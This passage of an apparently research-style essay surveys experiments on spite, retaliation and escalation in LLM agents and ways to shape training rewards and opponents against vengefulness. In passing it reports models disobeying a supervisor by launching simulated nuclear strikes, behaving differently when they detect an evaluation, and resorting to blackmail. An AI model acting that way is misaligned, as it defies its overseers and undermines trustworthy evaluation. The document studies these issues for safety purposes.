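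More capable models do respond to a known ending. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played a game in which each player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player's best outcome is attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Each model played 20 games in each of four conditions, for 320 in all. When two players didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew there would be exactly ten rounds, every game did. In the other two conditions, 81.3% of games ended in an attack with three players, and 42.5% did when two players could exchange messages.

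None of this is retaliation, because the victim never gets another turn and nearly all the attackers in the two-player baseline struck in the first round, before anyone had wronged them. In that baseline, games that ended in an attack had an average of 0.02 peaceful rounds beforehand. The private reasoning Chupilkin recorded in that condition was partly about the need to strike first and partly about keeping the peace. A small change would make the game a test of vengefulness. After an attack, the victim could get one final move in which it could accept a loss to hurt the attacker, with nothing to gain.

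To remove the instrumental benefit of punishing, a test must keep the target from realising that anyone has punished it, which is why the seller in the table blames a faulty disk. The Qwen experiment assured punishers only that their targets would not know who had punished them. The targets would still lose tokens and might contribute more next time, which could benefit an instrumental punisher.

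Even then, the model may suspect that the experimenter is watching. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and describes this risk as especially high in simulations that look nothing like the models' usual work. A model that suspects a test might avoid revenge to look safe. It might also treat the exercise as a story and take revenge because the plot seems to call for it. Placing the decision about whether to retaliate inside a long, dull purchasing task should reduce both problems.

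### Price, repair and proportion

An agent's v can be measured in a last deal by dividing the most it will pay to punish by the harm the punishment does. The vengeful buyer in the table would pay up to 4 to do 8 of damage, so its v is 0.5. *Outraged AI* found that models put emotion ahead of cost when punishing unfair players. This might suggest a high v, though a fixed rule against unfairness could produce the same behaviour.

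Models may also react to the size of the numbers instead of the trade-off. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This doesn't change which choice earns more points, but they report that it changed how much GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large cooperated. A test of whether an agent will give up points to harm another therefore needs a control that multiplies the points lost and the harm by the same amount. An agent that is weighing one against the other should behave the same way at both scales. They also found that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, with games in English and Vietnamese giving different results.

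The test should also vary the restitution, with the seller offering an apology alone, a refund alone, both or neither, to show which the agent responds to. A seller that can cheat and apologise every time loses nothing by apologising, so an instrumental punisher with more deals to come should give more weight to a refund. A vengeful agent might accept either, while a grudge-holder might accept neither.

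Some evidence on repair comes from Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, who studied Gemini Pro in two repeated games, one of which is the commodity market from the externality game. They described each agent as if it maximised its own payoff, plus a weight θ times the other agents' payoffs, minus a penalty for choosing a different action from theirs. The size of that penalty, γ, represents how firmly the agent answers like with like. After each round it becomes

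ργ + E − sA,

or zero if that is negative. E is how far the rival went above the cooperative level in that round, A is how far it went below it, and ρ and s are constants, with ρ between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and s is 1. If the rival overproduces by 0.2, γ rises from 0 to 0.2. If the rival then merely returns to the cooperative level, γ falls to 0.1 and then 0.05. But if it makes amends by producing 0.1 less than the cooperative level, γ drops straight to zero.

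The rest of the model also describes an instrumental punisher. The weight θ falls almost to zero when a rival deviates, but it does not depend on earlier rounds, so it recovers once the rival stops. The penalty disappears in the last round, and also when matching the rival would hurt the agent too much.

However, Yao and colleagues derived these equations partly from the agents' written reasoning, and at least one of their prompts told agents to aim for cooperation and punish anyone who exploited them. The agents may have been following those instructions.

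A test can also miss grudges if it has no category for them. Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise four standard strategies in the models' play: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (which copies the other player's last move) and win-stay-lose-shift (which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't). A player that cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects forever fits none of these, so the classifier would have to mislabel it or report low confidence.

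The size of a punishment relative to the harm is the weakest evidence of motive. If cheating earns the seller 6 and the buyer always catches it, a penalty slightly above 6 is enough to deter it. If the buyer catches only half of all cheating, the penalty has to be above 12, so an agent that punishes only to deter may have good reason to do more damage than it suffered. A better test gives the agent a choice between two punishments that deter equally well and reduce its own payoff equally. An agent that picks the more destructive one is either escalatory or getting something from the extra damage.

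### Who gets punished in public-goods games

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reported that the models it tested tended to punish the larger contributors and showed little sign of revenge. The first finding is less uniform, and the second less informative, than that summary suggests. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and could contribute to a shared pot, where every token returned 0.4 to each player. They could then spend one token to remove three from another player.

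For each extra token a player contributed, the punishment it received rose by 0.62 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.54 with the 7-billion one and 0.41 with the 14-billion one. There was almost no relationship with the 3-billion model, and with the 32-billion one, low contributors received more punishment. The option to punish also lowered the Qwen models' final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas in experiments with people it raised them by about 12. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect.

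The evidence against revenge is that the punishment an agent received in one round correlated only weakly with the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.12 across the six model sizes. But the punishment prompt in the paper's appendix lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier punishments. An agent can't retaliate for a punishment it doesn't know about, so the weak correlation doesn't rule out vengefulness.

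The first round is better evidence, because nobody has punished anyone yet. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion models punished high contributors heavily in that round, so this can't have been payback. The 7-billion model punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the game as a whole. Small models may have misread the task, for instance by assigning larger numbers to larger contributions. Asking them a few questions about the rules before play would help detect this. The study is a working draft, and it reports that the targeting results were unstable across model sizes and wordings.

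### Simulated military crises

Crisis simulations measure escalation, which may have nothing to do with revenge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts, and that most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

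*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer exchanges. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

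Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts. They de-escalated after 18% of the moves that reached tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating move any model made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

The games gave the players good reasons to escalate, so these results may not show vengefulness. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, and its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. A last-minute strike could still win the game, so it was very different from punishing in a last round where nothing is at stake. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

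The roles also make it hard to tell whether a model is vengeful. Some scenarios told the players that backing down would cost them allies, and Claude justified one large escalation by saying that rivals around the world were watching. The game had no other rivals, but the argument makes sense within the story. The simulation's memory system also let most past events fade while keeping major betrayals prominent, so a model that seemed to hold a grudge might only have been responding to what the software kept showing it. And because no player ever made a concession, the games provide no evidence of how a model would respond to one.

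Payne included random accidents that replaced a player's chosen action with a more severe one. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, and 46 accidents occurred. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's action beyond what it had chosen. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule because accidents never made an action less severe.

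The post also objects to news coverage suggesting that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes that figure as the share of games with nuclear threats. Actual use was still common. Claude reached at least tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

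The accidents could be useful for studying retaliation because they are provocations that arrive at random. A researcher could compare how opponents responded to an accidental escalation with how they responded to a similar move made on purpose. In Payne's study, opponents never learned that an escalation was accidental. If some of them did, the comparison would show whether the models retaliate against any harm or only against deliberate wrongs.

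A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), shows how unstable a model's answers can be. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of the time. Adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate for three models.

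All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so a single run provides very little evidence of a model's disposition. The model could still have a stable disposition, since one that always has an 80% chance of picking a certain option will pick it five times in a row only 33% of the time.

Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That looks more like a judgement about what suits North Korea than an aggressive trait in the model. A test of vengefulness could similarly mistake role-play for a trait if it gave the model a character known for revenge. The models also gave each piece of advice in isolation, with no opponent to retaliate against.

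### Reasoning and internal representations

Written reasoning can show that a model misunderstood the rules or thought the game would continue. GPT-5.2 gave an instrumental reason for one of the strikes that an accident turned into all-out war. Before the strike, it wrote that it wanted to limit the attack to military targets and force the opponent to halt. But the written reason may not be the real cause. Payne required the models to explain any difference between their forecasts and their actions, and a model can produce a respectable explanation for almost anything. A stronger test would be to edit the reasoning, for example by removing a claim that punishment will deter the opponent, and see whether the model still punishes.

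Researchers can also look inside the network. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern they could measure or artificially strengthen. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern while the model read about certain activities lowered its preference for them by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. Emotion patterns also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail.

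Weakening the model's "angry" pattern would be more informative than finding it during a decision to punish. These patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including other people's, so finding one wouldn't show that the model wanted revenge. If weakening the pattern stopped the model from punishing in last deals, but it still punished when it had future business to protect, anger was probably driving the pointless punishment.

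Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's internal activity, though the model can refer back to emotional passages earlier in the conversation. A language model's grudge might therefore depend on a record of the offence. A tester could check this by deleting the record, or replacing it with a neutral summary, and seeing whether the agent stops punishing the offender. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could hold a grudge for much longer than one that starts each task afresh.

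### Prompted play and trained dispositions

Chupilkin, Payne, Yao, Jensen, Huynh and their colleagues all tested existing models with prompts. Their results show how those models play particular games, but none of their comparisons isolated the effect of multi-agent training. The Qwen study compared two stages of training and found that instruction-tuned models began by contributing more than base models, which have only learned to predict text, but it didn't make the same comparison for punishment. Tran and Yu came closer by varying the training opponent, but they measured only how their agents behaved, not why.

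The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that current models' motives reveal much about future agents, because those motives mostly reflect training to be helpful and harmless. It recommends studying one property at a time, such as spite, across many different tasks.

A tester could save a copy of the model before multi-agent training and another afterwards, and give both the same set of contrasts without assigning them a role. A third copy, trained for just as long on tasks with no other agents, would show whether any change came from the other agents or from more training. If training raised the rate of pointless last-deal punishment from 10% to 20%, the tester would need about 200 independent trials per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards. That is ten times as many as Chupilkin ran for each model in each condition.

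## Reward and selection rules

If multi-agent training has made a model more spiteful, the developer could start by changing what the training rewards. The easiest pressure to remove is selection on relative performance, because it rewards an agent for hurting others even when nobody changes their behaviour in response.

### Scoring agents against one another

Suppose a developer scores each of N agents by its own earnings minus the average earnings of the other N − 1. One agent can pay c to inflict harm h on one of the others. Its own earnings fall by c and the others' average falls by h/(N − 1), so the attack raises its score whenever

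h/(N − 1) > c.

The cheated buyer could destroy files worth 8 to the seller, at a loss of 3 to itself. If they are the only two contestants (N = 2), destroying the files raises the buyer's score by 5, whether or not the seller cheated. With 11 contestants, the others' average falls by only 0.8, so the buyer's score drops by 2.2. The buyer would gain only if the damage exceeded 30. Some attacks still raise the attacker's score in a large group, such as those that involve no loss to the attacker or that harm everyone else at once, like crashing a shared server.

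Economists have found the same dilution in competitions between people. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) credits Konrad with calling it the dispersion effect. A saboteur alone spends the effort to weaken a rival, but all the other contestants share the benefit. The effect is weaker if only the top place counts. If two of the 11 agents are far ahead and only the winner survives, each gains about as much from the other's losses as from its own earnings. A later survey, *Sabotage in contests* (2015), notes that contestants aim most sabotage at the most able contestants, so this kind of selection could discard the most capable agents.

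A larger gap between the rewards for winning and losing can also encourage sabotage. In a laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments* found that people worked harder but also sabotaged more when the pay gap was wider. Amegashie cites studies of Spanish football in which fouls increased after a win became worth three points instead of two. To narrow the gap, a developer could keep the better half of its agents instead of only the winner, though this would also weaken the incentive to do well.

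Adding contestants doesn't remove the incentive to lower an opponent's payoff if selection compares agents in pairs. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models a population in which two random members meet, and the one that does worse may switch to the other's strategy. If a share w of selection depends on this comparison and the rest on average earnings, selection acts as if each agent received its own payoff minus w times its opponent's, however large the population is.

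They applied this to the Hawk–Dove game, where two agents compete for a resource. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks have a damaging fight. In simulations with 1,000 agents, a resource worth 0.4 and fight damage of 0.6, the number of hawks settled at 667 when w was 0, 815 when it was 0.1 and 1,000 when it was 0.2. The average payoff is 0.067 when w is 0 and −0.1 when it is 0.2, compared with 0.2 in a population of only doves. In a different model, based on the ultimatum game, *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) found that spite did become rarer in larger populations under strong selection. Population size is therefore an unreliable safeguard.

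### Ranking agents only against those they never meet

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which players can occasionally deduct 100 points from their opponent, undetected and without losing any themselves. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one that cares about its rank would always want to, even if it had to give up a few of its own points.

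His remedy is to split the contestants at random into groups A and B. Every agent in A plays every agent in B, and nobody plays within their own group. The organisers then rank each group separately. An A agent that hurts a B opponent still lowers its own score by c, but it no longer gains the benefit h/(N − 1), because it isn't ranked against the agent it harmed.

This assumes that the matches are separate. If the B agents remember or learn from earlier matches, an A agent could still gain by leaving an opponent poorer or more hostile when rival A agents face it later.

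The split also makes the ranking less accurate. With 40 contestants, each agent meets 20 opponents (Oesterheld says 19) instead of 39, which makes the random error in its average score about 40% larger. Outsiders may merge the rankings. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can rerun the tournament as a single table, and if they publish the scores, anyone can compare the two winners. Once a merged ranking carries prestige, contestants again have a reason to be spiteful. The organisers could publish only the ranks, but that would hide how close the results were and might encourage contestants to gamble on coming first.

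Outsiders are less of a threat to a developer running a private tournament, but the developer could undo the split by keeping whichever group winner scored higher. Testing both winners against new opponents would avoid this. The developer could also stop ranking agents and use absolute scores, as Macé and colleagues recommend. Oesterheld considers it impractical to pay human entrants in proportion to their scores, partly because this rewards people just for entering. That problem doesn't arise when one developer owns all the agents.

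### Normalized rewards

Some training methods compare scores automatically. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, a model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then reinforces the attempts with positive advantages.

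Whether comparing results within a group recreates relative-performance selection depends on what the group contains. None of the following three methods recreates it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) runs several games from the same random seed and compares an agent's earnings in one game with its earnings in the others, so hurting the other player doesn't help the agent in that comparison. *GRPO-GCC* (2025) compares one agent's candidate actions with one another. The standard version for teams, which *Dr. MAS* (2026) takes as its starting point, compares a whole team's attempts and gives every member the same advantage.

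Putting rivals from the same game in one group would reward an agent for harming them under the same condition as rewarding its margin over the others. This is because an agent's earnings minus the average of all N agents equals (N − 1)/N times that margin. Subtracting an average is normally harmless because the average doesn't depend on the action being judged, but a rival's earnings in the same game do depend on it. A developer could easily make this mistake in self-play, where the two sides may see almost identical prompts. The claim that this mistake would make models spiteful is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

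### What absolute scores leave in place

Scoring each agent on its own earnings removes the reward for harming others only when the harm doesn't change what they do. In the externality game, spite raised an agent's own earnings because its rival backed down, so this scoring still rewards spite. Splitting the contestants into two groups wouldn't help either, because an agent can gain just as much when an opponent in the other group backs down.

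Rewarding agents for their absolute scores doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Piche and colleagues trained several open-source models with GRPO, rewarding each agent only for its own earnings. The models learned to play greedily in all three test games (a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items).

### Rewarding agents for others' welfare

To counteract rewards for spite, Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding agents partly for benefiting others. An agent that earns r would receive

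r + α × (the others' total earnings),

with a positive α. If the developer also scores agents against the average of the others, the net weight on each other agent's earnings is α − 1/(N − 1). An α of 0.1 is then enough to cancel the spiteful pressure among 11 agents, but with two agents it takes an α of 1.

This kind of reward favours restraint. In the commodity market, two agents that adopted an α of 1/3 as their own preference would each produce 0.3 and earn 0.12, compared with 0.111 for two egoists. But if an egoist met one of these altruists, the egoist would earn 0.141 and the altruist 0.094. Piche and colleagues also describe a version in which every agent receives the sum of everyone's earnings, so α is 1. An agent that fully adopted this aim would stop producing when it met an egoist, which could collect the monopoly profit of 0.25. The same agent would never fight an entrant in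 Selten's game, because the two firms earn a total of 4 if they share the market and nothing in a price war.

Some existing models have a similar weakness. Piche and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning and found it cooperative enough for greedy agents to exploit.

They prefer a method called Advantage Alignment, in which concern for the other player depends on how the game has gone so far. At each step, training replaces the agent's own advantage, A₁, with

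A₁ + b·S·A₂.

A₂ is the other player's advantage at that step, S is a sum of the agent's own earlier advantages with more weight on recent ones, and b is a positive constant. Training therefore reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well (S is positive) and actions that hurt the other player when it has been doing badly (S is negative). Piche and colleagues report that the resulting models cooperated, punished greedy players and weren't exploited by a greedy agent that trained against them. An exploiter might still try to behave well for a while and then cheat while S is still positive.

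The formula also rewards punishment in the last step of a game. Suppose b is 1, S is −2, and a final act of retaliation has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and −1 for the other player. The total is −0.5 + (−2)(−1) = 1.5, so training reinforces the retaliation even though the agent can't benefit from it later. This makes the agent's threats credible, as spite did for the incumbent, but it might also teach the agent to value revenge. Last-deal tests like the one with the cheated buyer could show whether this happens.

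### Penalising harm

Another option is to subtract λ times the harm that an agent inflicts. For the cheated buyer, F was the expected future benefit of punishing and v was the value it put on each unit of harm to a wrongdoer. If the buyer adopted the penalty as a preference, it would punish only when

F + v·h > c + λ·h.

Setting λ equal to v cancels the desire for revenge and leaves an agent that punishes only for instrumental reasons. A larger λ also suppresses useful punishment. With a λ of 0.5, a buyer with no desire for revenge would destroy the seller's files only to protect future business worth more than 7. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 3. A seller that knew this could cheat whenever less than 7 was at stake. It could also make retaliation less likely by arranging its affairs so that any response would hurt it badly, which raises h.

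Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to limit this weakness by penalising exploitability as well. Their reward is

payoff − λₑ × exploitability − λ꜀ × collusion − λₓ × outside harm.

Payoff is measured in games with cooperative partners. Exploitability is the average amount that a set of adversaries earn above a fair payoff, and outside harm includes wasted resources and failed negotiations. The experiments used five games to train two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. In a simplified form of poker, the adversaries had no advantage over the best version of either model. That result covers only the adversaries in the training set, so a new adversary might still find a weakness.

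The exploitability penalty could encourage spite. As Arumugam and colleagues define it, the penalty can fall below zero, so an agent keeps gaining reward as it pushes an adversary further below the fair payoff. The payoff term covers only games with cooperative partners, so it doesn't count what the agent loses against adversaries. Counting only the adversary's gains above the fair payoff would remove this incentive.

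With GRPO, a penalty also has to differ between the attempts in a group. Suppose two attempts earn 5 and 3, and both incur a penalty of 2. The rewards become 3 and 1, but each is still 1 away from the average, so the penalty has no effect. In preliminary tests by Arumugam and colleagues on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, exploitability was still about 0.33 after 100 training steps with a shared penalty. They report a small improvement, to 0.312 by step 35, when they compared rewards round by round. However, their printed algorithm still subtracts the same penalty from every attempt, so it should cancel out. Elsewhere they describe measuring exploitability separately for each attempt, which would solve the problem. A penalty on harm likewise has to apply to the attempt that caused the harm.

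### Paying agents to punish

Some researchers have rewarded punishment instead. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained populations of five small neural-network agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, an agent could give up 10 points of reward to reduce another's by 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 or 12 points, depending on the version, for a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. All the populations learned to cooperate when punishing a defector brought a net gain, but none learned to punish or cooperate when it brought a net loss, even when agents had public reputations and could choose their partners.

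During training, the agents also punished cooperators. When agents could punish only their own partners, this was common early on and discouraged cooperation. They began to focus on defectors after about episode 140 of 2,000, and cooperation spread quickly around episode 350. When uninvolved agents punished instead, cooperation came sooner and reached a higher level, but the agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before all the agents had learned whom to punish. These populations cooperated more than those with direct punishment but received less reward, because agents kept giving up reward to punish others.

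This kind of bounty rewards harm even in the last round, so it could teach an agent to like punishing wrongdoers as easily as it could teach deterrence. An agent might also provoke others into defecting to collect the bounty. In this experiment, the environment labeled the defectors. An exploiter that could tamper with those labels could turn the punishers against honest agents.

### Punishment that stops when it fails

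*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, APC, that does not use the bounty. The researchers write the punishment rule in advance, and the agents learn only how to play and how to recognise harm.

Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. The network assigns a probability to each action and learns to maximise −r + βH, where r is the agent's own reward, H is higher when the probabilities are more even, and β sets the weight on H. More harmful actions therefore get higher probabilities. An action counts as a defection if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible actions.

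The rule then decides whether to punish. It divides play into periods called windows, and a window counts as ineffective if defections were at least as frequent as in the previous window or close to their past average. Windows in which defections were already rare don't count as ineffective. In window m, the agent punishes a defection with probability

p = 1 − (ineffective windows so far)/(m − 1).

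The punishment's intensity, w, is the probability of the action taken divided by the probability of the most harmful action. The punisher pays w·c and the target loses w·δ, where c and δ are the cost and the fine at full intensity. An agent's total reward is its earnings minus the punishment costs and fines it pays.

Tang and colleagues first tested APC on a five-player public goods game. Each player can contribute 1, which the game triples and splits equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and loses 0.4. A defector loses 4δ if the other four punish it fully, so contributing is the better choice when δ is above 0.1. In the experiments, full cooperation required a δ of at least 0.3, or 0.2 if punishing cost no more than 0.4. The 0.1 threshold assumes that everyone always punishes at full strength, which the adaptive rule doesn't guarantee.

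They then used four games on small grids. The table compares the agents' combined earnings, excluding fines and punishment costs, under APC, a version of it with an untrained harm detector, and a version that punished every defection it detected.

| Game | Temptation | APC | Untrained detector | Always punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, 2 agents | Taking the partner's coins, which gains 1 and costs the partner 2 | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
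| Snowdrift, 4 agents | Leaving others to clear snow, which gives everyone 6 and costs the clearer 4 | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag Hunt, 4 agents | Hunting a hare alone for 1 instead of joining a hunt for a stag worth 10 | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | Picking forbidden berries worth 4, which cuts the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1 | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

Tang and colleagues compared APC with seven other methods and report that APC did best. Four were general learning methods with an added option to punish: independent learners (IA2C); LOLA, which anticipates how opponents will learn; SI, which rewards influence over others; and D3C, which mixes the agents' rewards. D3C did well in the first three grid games but worse than the independent learners in Foraging. The other three methods were built around punishment. RL Punish used a separate network to choose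 whom to punish, while LPOLA and CNM gave agents extra reward for punishing. In the Coin Game, both CNM agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. LPOLA did worse than the independent learners in the other three games. These results strengthen the case against giving agents extra reward for punishing.

Reducing ineffective punishment made almost no difference to the results in the table, because the other agents were also learning and soon stopped defecting. Against a scripted opponent that always defected, however, APC punished less and less, while the version without this feature kept punishing it. In a modified public goods game, APC also punished players more heavily the less they contributed. The intensity was 1 for players who contributed nothing, 0.79 for those who contributed 0.1 and 0.70 for those who contributed 0.2, and full contributors were not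 punished.

An exploiter that can withstand the early fines could take advantage of this restraint and then defect almost freely. Tang and colleagues treat the first windows as effective by default, so by their formula the chance of punishing a constant defector falls to 1/2 in window 3, 1/3 in window 4 and 1/10 in window 11.

APC could also punish agents that have done nothing wrong, because it treats whatever hurts the punisher most as a defection. In Selten's game, it would count opening a shop as a defection and fight the entrant. It sets the intensity of punishment by comparing an action with the worst one available, so it punishes even a trivial harm in full if the other agent couldn't have done anything worse.

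Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested APC only in fairly simple environments. They also chose the size of the fines themselves, to offset what an agent could gain by defecting. The punishment rule was fixed, so the experiment can't show whether agents that learned their own rule would become vengeful. A developer could run a similar rule outside a language model or train the model to follow it, but a trained model might learn to punish the same way for a different reason.

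## The choice of training opponents

Which behaviour succeeds under a given set of reward rules depends largely on an agent's co-players. Tran and Yu trained a small model to set prices, and it learned to ignore its rival, keep prices high or match price cuts, depending on the opponent it trained against. A developer could use this effect by choosing opponents against which an agent does well if it resists exploitation but badly if it holds a grudge.

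Most of the research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version used here, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point each round and the other agent gains 2. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 point each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

### Simple opponents, copies and penitents

An agent that meets only unconditional cooperators learns to exploit them, because defecting earns it 2 per round instead of 1. An agent that meets only unconditional defectors learns to defect too, because cooperating would lose it 1 per round. This isn't vengefulness, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma both protects the agent and hurts the other player, so the agent never has to accept a loss to retaliate against a defector. Training against pointless revenge requires a separate move that harms the co-player but also lowers the agent's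 own payoff, like destroying the seller's files. Unconditional defectors then become useful, because an agent that punishes them takes a loss without changing their behavior.

Training an agent against copies of itself has a limited effect on how it retaliates. If two copies both defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, so they tend to keep defecting. If both cooperate, neither ever sees a defection, so a copy that would forgive after one round earns exactly as much as one that would retaliate forever, and training doesn't favour either. The retaliation is off-path behaviour, like the price war in Selten's game.

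An opponent that makes a mistake and then makes amends exposes the difference. Suppose the opponent defects by mistake in round 5 of a 20-round game, then cooperates again even while the agent retaliates. In one version, if the agent defects in both rounds 6 and 7, the opponent gives up and defects until the end. In the other version, the opponent keeps cooperating whatever the agent does.

| The agent's response to the error | Earnings against a penitent with a limit | Earnings against a penitent without one |
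|---|---|---|
| Overlooks it | 18 | 18 |
| Retaliates once | 19 | 19 |
| Retaliates for the rest of the game | 7 | 33 |

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists four properties that Robert Axelrod found in the successful strategies of his early computer tournaments: never defecting first, retaliating, resuming cooperation once the opponent reforms, and being easy to understand. An agent can learn to resume cooperation only by playing against opponents that reform, and only if it loses something by refusing. A developer who filled the training pool with opponents that apologise endlessly would therefore reward grudges, or at least behaviour that looks just like them.

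### Extortion

Another kind of opponent, the extorter, cooperates just often enough to keep its victim cooperating. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can force an unfair split of the gains on any opponent that only adapts to earn more. Over a long game, an extortion strategy with factor χ guarantees that the extorter earns χ times as much as its opponent, counting only what each earns above the payoff for mutual defection.

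Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, give a formula for such strategies in this game. With a χ of 3, the extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. If the opponent cooperates in a share y of rounds, the extorter cooperates in a share 5y/7. The opponent then earns

2 × 5y/7 − y = 3y/7

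per round, and the extorter earns

2y − 5y/7 = 9y/7,

which is three times as much whatever y is. The opponent's earnings rise with y, so an agent that only wants the best reply to what it faces will cooperate in every round. It gets 0.43 and the extorter gets 1.29.

Refusing removes the extorter's profit, but the agent also gives something up.

| How the agent responds | Agent earns per round | Extorter earns per round |
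|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| Copies the extorter's last move, but forgives a quarter of defections | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Defects in every round | 0 | 0 |

Against an extorter that never changes, an agent earns more by giving in than by forgiving a quarter of defections or always defecting, so training against a pool of fixed extorters would teach agents to submit. Refusing to give in is better only if the extorter can learn that it would earn more by playing fairly. Suppose the extorter relents after some number of rounds and both players then earn 1 per round. In a 100-round game, the agent that forgives a quarter of defections earns more than the one that gives in if the extorter relents within about 74 rounds. The agent that always defects does so only if the extorter relents within about 57 rounds and the agent then starts cooperating too.

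The partly forgiving agent also gives the extorter more reason to become fairer. If the extorter cooperates with probability p after a cooperative move, it earns (2 − p)/(4 − 3p) against this agent, which is 0.69 when p is 5/7, 0.85 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 1. Each small step towards fairness therefore raises the extorter's payoff. Against an agent that always defects, the extorter earns nothing at any value of p, so a learner that tries small changes has no reason to become fairer. Chen and Fu call a strategy "unbending" if an extorter facing it does best by making χ as small as possible, and the partly forgiving agent meets their conditions. In this case at least, permanent retaliation leaves the victim with a lower payoff and is less effective at making the extorter fairer.

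Machine learning can produce an unbending strategy without a designer who has fairness in mind. The unbending player in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) is PSO Gambler, a strategy that a machine-learning algorithm optimised for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Extorters also do badly against each other. If each cooperates 5/7 as often as the other, cooperation falls to zero and both earn nothing. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, since a successful extorter then doesn't keep meeting other extorters. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that strategies that forgive defectors come to dominate all but the smallest evolving populations. If these results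 carry over to machine learning, an agent that trains largely among its own copies should gain little by becoming an extorter. A developer who wants extorters as training opponents should train them separately, because otherwise they will probably disappear.

### Opponent shaping

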